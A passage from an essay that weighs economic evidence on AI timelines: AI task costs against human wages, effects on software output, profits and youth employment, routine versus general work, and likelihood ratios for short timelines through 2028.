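- The one it completes half the time costs $130, plus a 50% chance of another $130 and a 25% chance of $1,000, which averages $445.
- The one it never completes costs $260 for two failed attempts and then $1,000.

The average cost is about $612, or 61% of the human cost. Only $45 of this goes to the AI company. Engineers still receive $567 for checking work and doing the tasks the AI failed, which is 43% less than before. Of the invented inputs, the hour of checking affects the result most, and it may be low for long tasks. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical staff would need half of their working week to read everything their agents produce.

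The people METR timed were also new to the code they worked on. Wiblin thinks someone who knew the code well could plausibly finish in a tenth of the time in some cases. The AI would then cost 30% as much as the human, instead of 3%.

Price doesn't seem to hold customers back. In the September 2025 edition of the Index, Anthropic found that businesses were only weakly sensitive to price, and that their usage depended more on what the models could do and how much a task was worth. Businesses also struggled to give the models the background information that complex work requires. If price isn't what limits use, a further fall in price is weak evidence about timelines. A sharp rise in the price of long tasks towards human wages would be stronger evidence against short timelines.

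### What happens to the customers

A business that replaces work with AI should produce the same with a smaller payroll or more with the same payroll. These effects should soon be large and appear in many industries if timelines are short, while if timelines are long, businesses should use AI heavily with a much smaller effect on their final output.

The evidence on software looks more like the second pattern. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. At the top of that range, those figures imply that each release takes more than twice as much coding activity as before.

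*Amdahl's law*, a rule from computer engineering, shows how that can happen. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, total output is multiplied by:

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

With s at 2.8, output rises by 30% if p is about 0.36, so the result is consistent with AI speeding up only a little over a third of the work that goes into a release. Even infinitely fast AI on that share would raise releases by only 56%. This calculation treats coding activity as a measure of speed, which overstates AI's speedup if much of the extra code is worthless.

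*What Indicators Should We Watch* based its slow scenario on this law. In that scenario, AI gets very good at well-defined problems, but those are only part of anyone's job. In Anthropic's interviews, customers similarly said that when engineers wrote code faster, the people responsible for reviewing code, closing deals and making strategic decisions had trouble keeping up.

The spread of AI has hardly affected companies' profits. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, reports that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue are scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed flat at 37%. If AI had replaced a lot of expensive labour, more companies would probably have reported an effect.

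That survey can overstate or understate AI's effect. A company that saved $1,000 and one that halved its costs both count as reporting an effect. The survey can also miss large savings, because if every firm in an industry cuts its costs, competition may push prices down and pass most of the benefit to customers. The gains may also come later, as the productivity J-curve implies.

Employment data are the most worrying evidence for workers and the hardest to interpret. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found no widespread displacement, but employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The simplest explanation is that AI does the tasks employers used to give beginners. Another is that many exposed jobs are in technology, where firms hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose. Beginners usually suffer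 first when companies stop hiring, whatever the reason.

Anthropic's interviews lend some support to the first explanation. Only two of the 58 companies had eliminated a role and laid someone off because of AI, but about two thirds said they were hiring fewer people than they otherwise would. Ten hired more people because of AI, mainly to install and support it. Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026) reports that one interviewee said their company bought tokens instead of hiring. Six start-ups built around AI estimated that without it they would need, on average, four times as many employees.

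When a company spends money on tokens instead of hiring someone, that money is automation-heavy revenue even though nobody lost a job. So the lack of layoffs doesn't show that AI revenue comes only from helping workers. The start-ups' figure is a guess about hypothetical companies, though, and a founder who had to pay for four times as many people might have chosen a smaller business. All 58 companies were also Anthropic customers, and the researchers didn't select them to be representative. The sample excludes companies that tried Claude and gave up on it.

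Official statistics can miss replaced work altogether. Nine of the companies cut back on outside contractors, and Qubit mentions a financial firm that let go of well over a hundred contractors, mostly data processors and developers abroad. Those losses wouldn't appear in the firm's payroll or in US employment figures. At another company, a manager complained that employees walked their dogs during the ten hours a week AI saved them, and those gains wouldn't appear in the figures either.

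### Routine work and general ability

Revenue from automating work could grow a lot without AI coming much closer to the milestone, because much office work is routine. Telephone companies replaced switchboard operators with machines that could only connect calls, and this wasn't a sign that machines would soon do every job. The contractors in Anthropic's interviews did work that a client can describe exactly, such as reviewing a contract or answering a customer's question. A company that could hire a stranger abroad for such tasks can use an AI instead.

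Replacing routine work could account for all AI revenue so far. If routine work makes up a tenth of the world's remote work (a share assumed for illustration), employers pay about $2 trillion a year for it. AI companies that replaced all of it at 5% of the wage would earn $100 billion a year, about as much as OpenAI and Anthropic were earning together in August 2026. Much of their revenue comes from other uses, but even if all $100 billion came from replacing work, that wouldn't require AI with general ability.

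The objection is strongest against the automation share and the price of AI, since both can look impressive on routine tasks alone. It is weaker against breadth. Each occupation has its own routine work, but AI that replaced most of the work in twenty very different occupations would have to handle a lot that nobody can specify in advance. At some point, general ability becomes a simpler explanation than twenty separate successes.

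Long, loosely specified work avoids the objection more directly. *What Indicators* gives the example of asking AI to draft the next marketing campaign, which requires it to search a company's files for information on the product, intended customers, brand rules and past campaign results. Its fast scenario requires AI to handle messy problems like these. The author had no clear idea how AI might gain this ability quickly, but thought the scenario depended on it. The essay also suggests watching whether people use AI for increasingly long tasks and find the results worth the wait and the cost.

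The strongest evidence for short timelines would be customers who repeatedly pay for AI to complete, without supervision, work they could have hired a person to do. Their payment would show that the result was worth something to them. If an employee supervises the AI, that employee may be supplying the judgement.

Several trials in 2026 tested whether AIs could do people's work, but not whether customers would pay for it. Wiblin describes simulated vending-machine businesses, an "AI Village" whose AIs organise live events, and a real shop and café where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. The Stockholm café lost most of its cash within two months. Running a small café involves few tasks as hard as those on METR's list, but the manager has to notice what needs doing, remember its promises and recover from its own mistakes for weeks.

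One café is weak evidence. Many new cafés lose money, and without a similar café run by a human manager, it's hard to say how much of the loss was due to the AI. The trial also predates GPT-6 and the other models released that autumn. Still, people with short timelines should expect AI managers to improve quickly. If a retail chain were paying for them by 2028, let them work unsupervised for a year and then renewed the contract, that would be strong evidence against long timelines.

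### How much each feature would count

Suppose that if timelines are short, there is a 50% chance that by the end of 2028 customers will commonly pay for AI to complete long, loosely specified work without supervision, and that if timelines are long, the chance is 10%. If this happens, the likelihood ratio is 5, which raises a 30% probability of short timelines to 68%. If it doesn't, the ratio is 50/90, or 0.56, which lowers the 30% to 19%.

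The ratios in the table are based on judgement rather than measurement. Each is the probability of clearly seeing the feature by the end of 2028 if timelines are short, divided by the probability if they are long. Fivefold revenue growth had a ratio of about 1.3 in the earlier calculation. Multiplying the ratios together would count some evidence twice, because the features overlap heavily. For example, AI that could run a business unsupervised would also change customers' payrolls.

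| Feature | What would favour short timelines | Latest reading | Likely ratio (judgement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid, unsupervised completion of long, loosely specified work | Customers in several industries buy it and renew | Trials only, and the café lost most of its cash | 5 to 10 |
| Effects on customers | Output rises while payrolls fall, well beyond technology firms | Less hiring but few layoffs; 37% of firms report a profit effect, unchanged | 3 to 5 |
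| Breadth beyond software | Spending by occupation approaches each occupation's share of pay | Computing is 35% of Claude.ai chats; API use grew more concentrated | 2 to 3 |
| Share of tasks handed over whole | It rises for long tasks, counted in hours or dollars | About 44% of Claude.ai chats in February 2026, roughly flat | 1.3 to 2 |
| Price against wages | AI stays far cheaper on long, messy work, including checking and failures | About 3% of human cost on METR's tasks | 1.1 to 1.5 |
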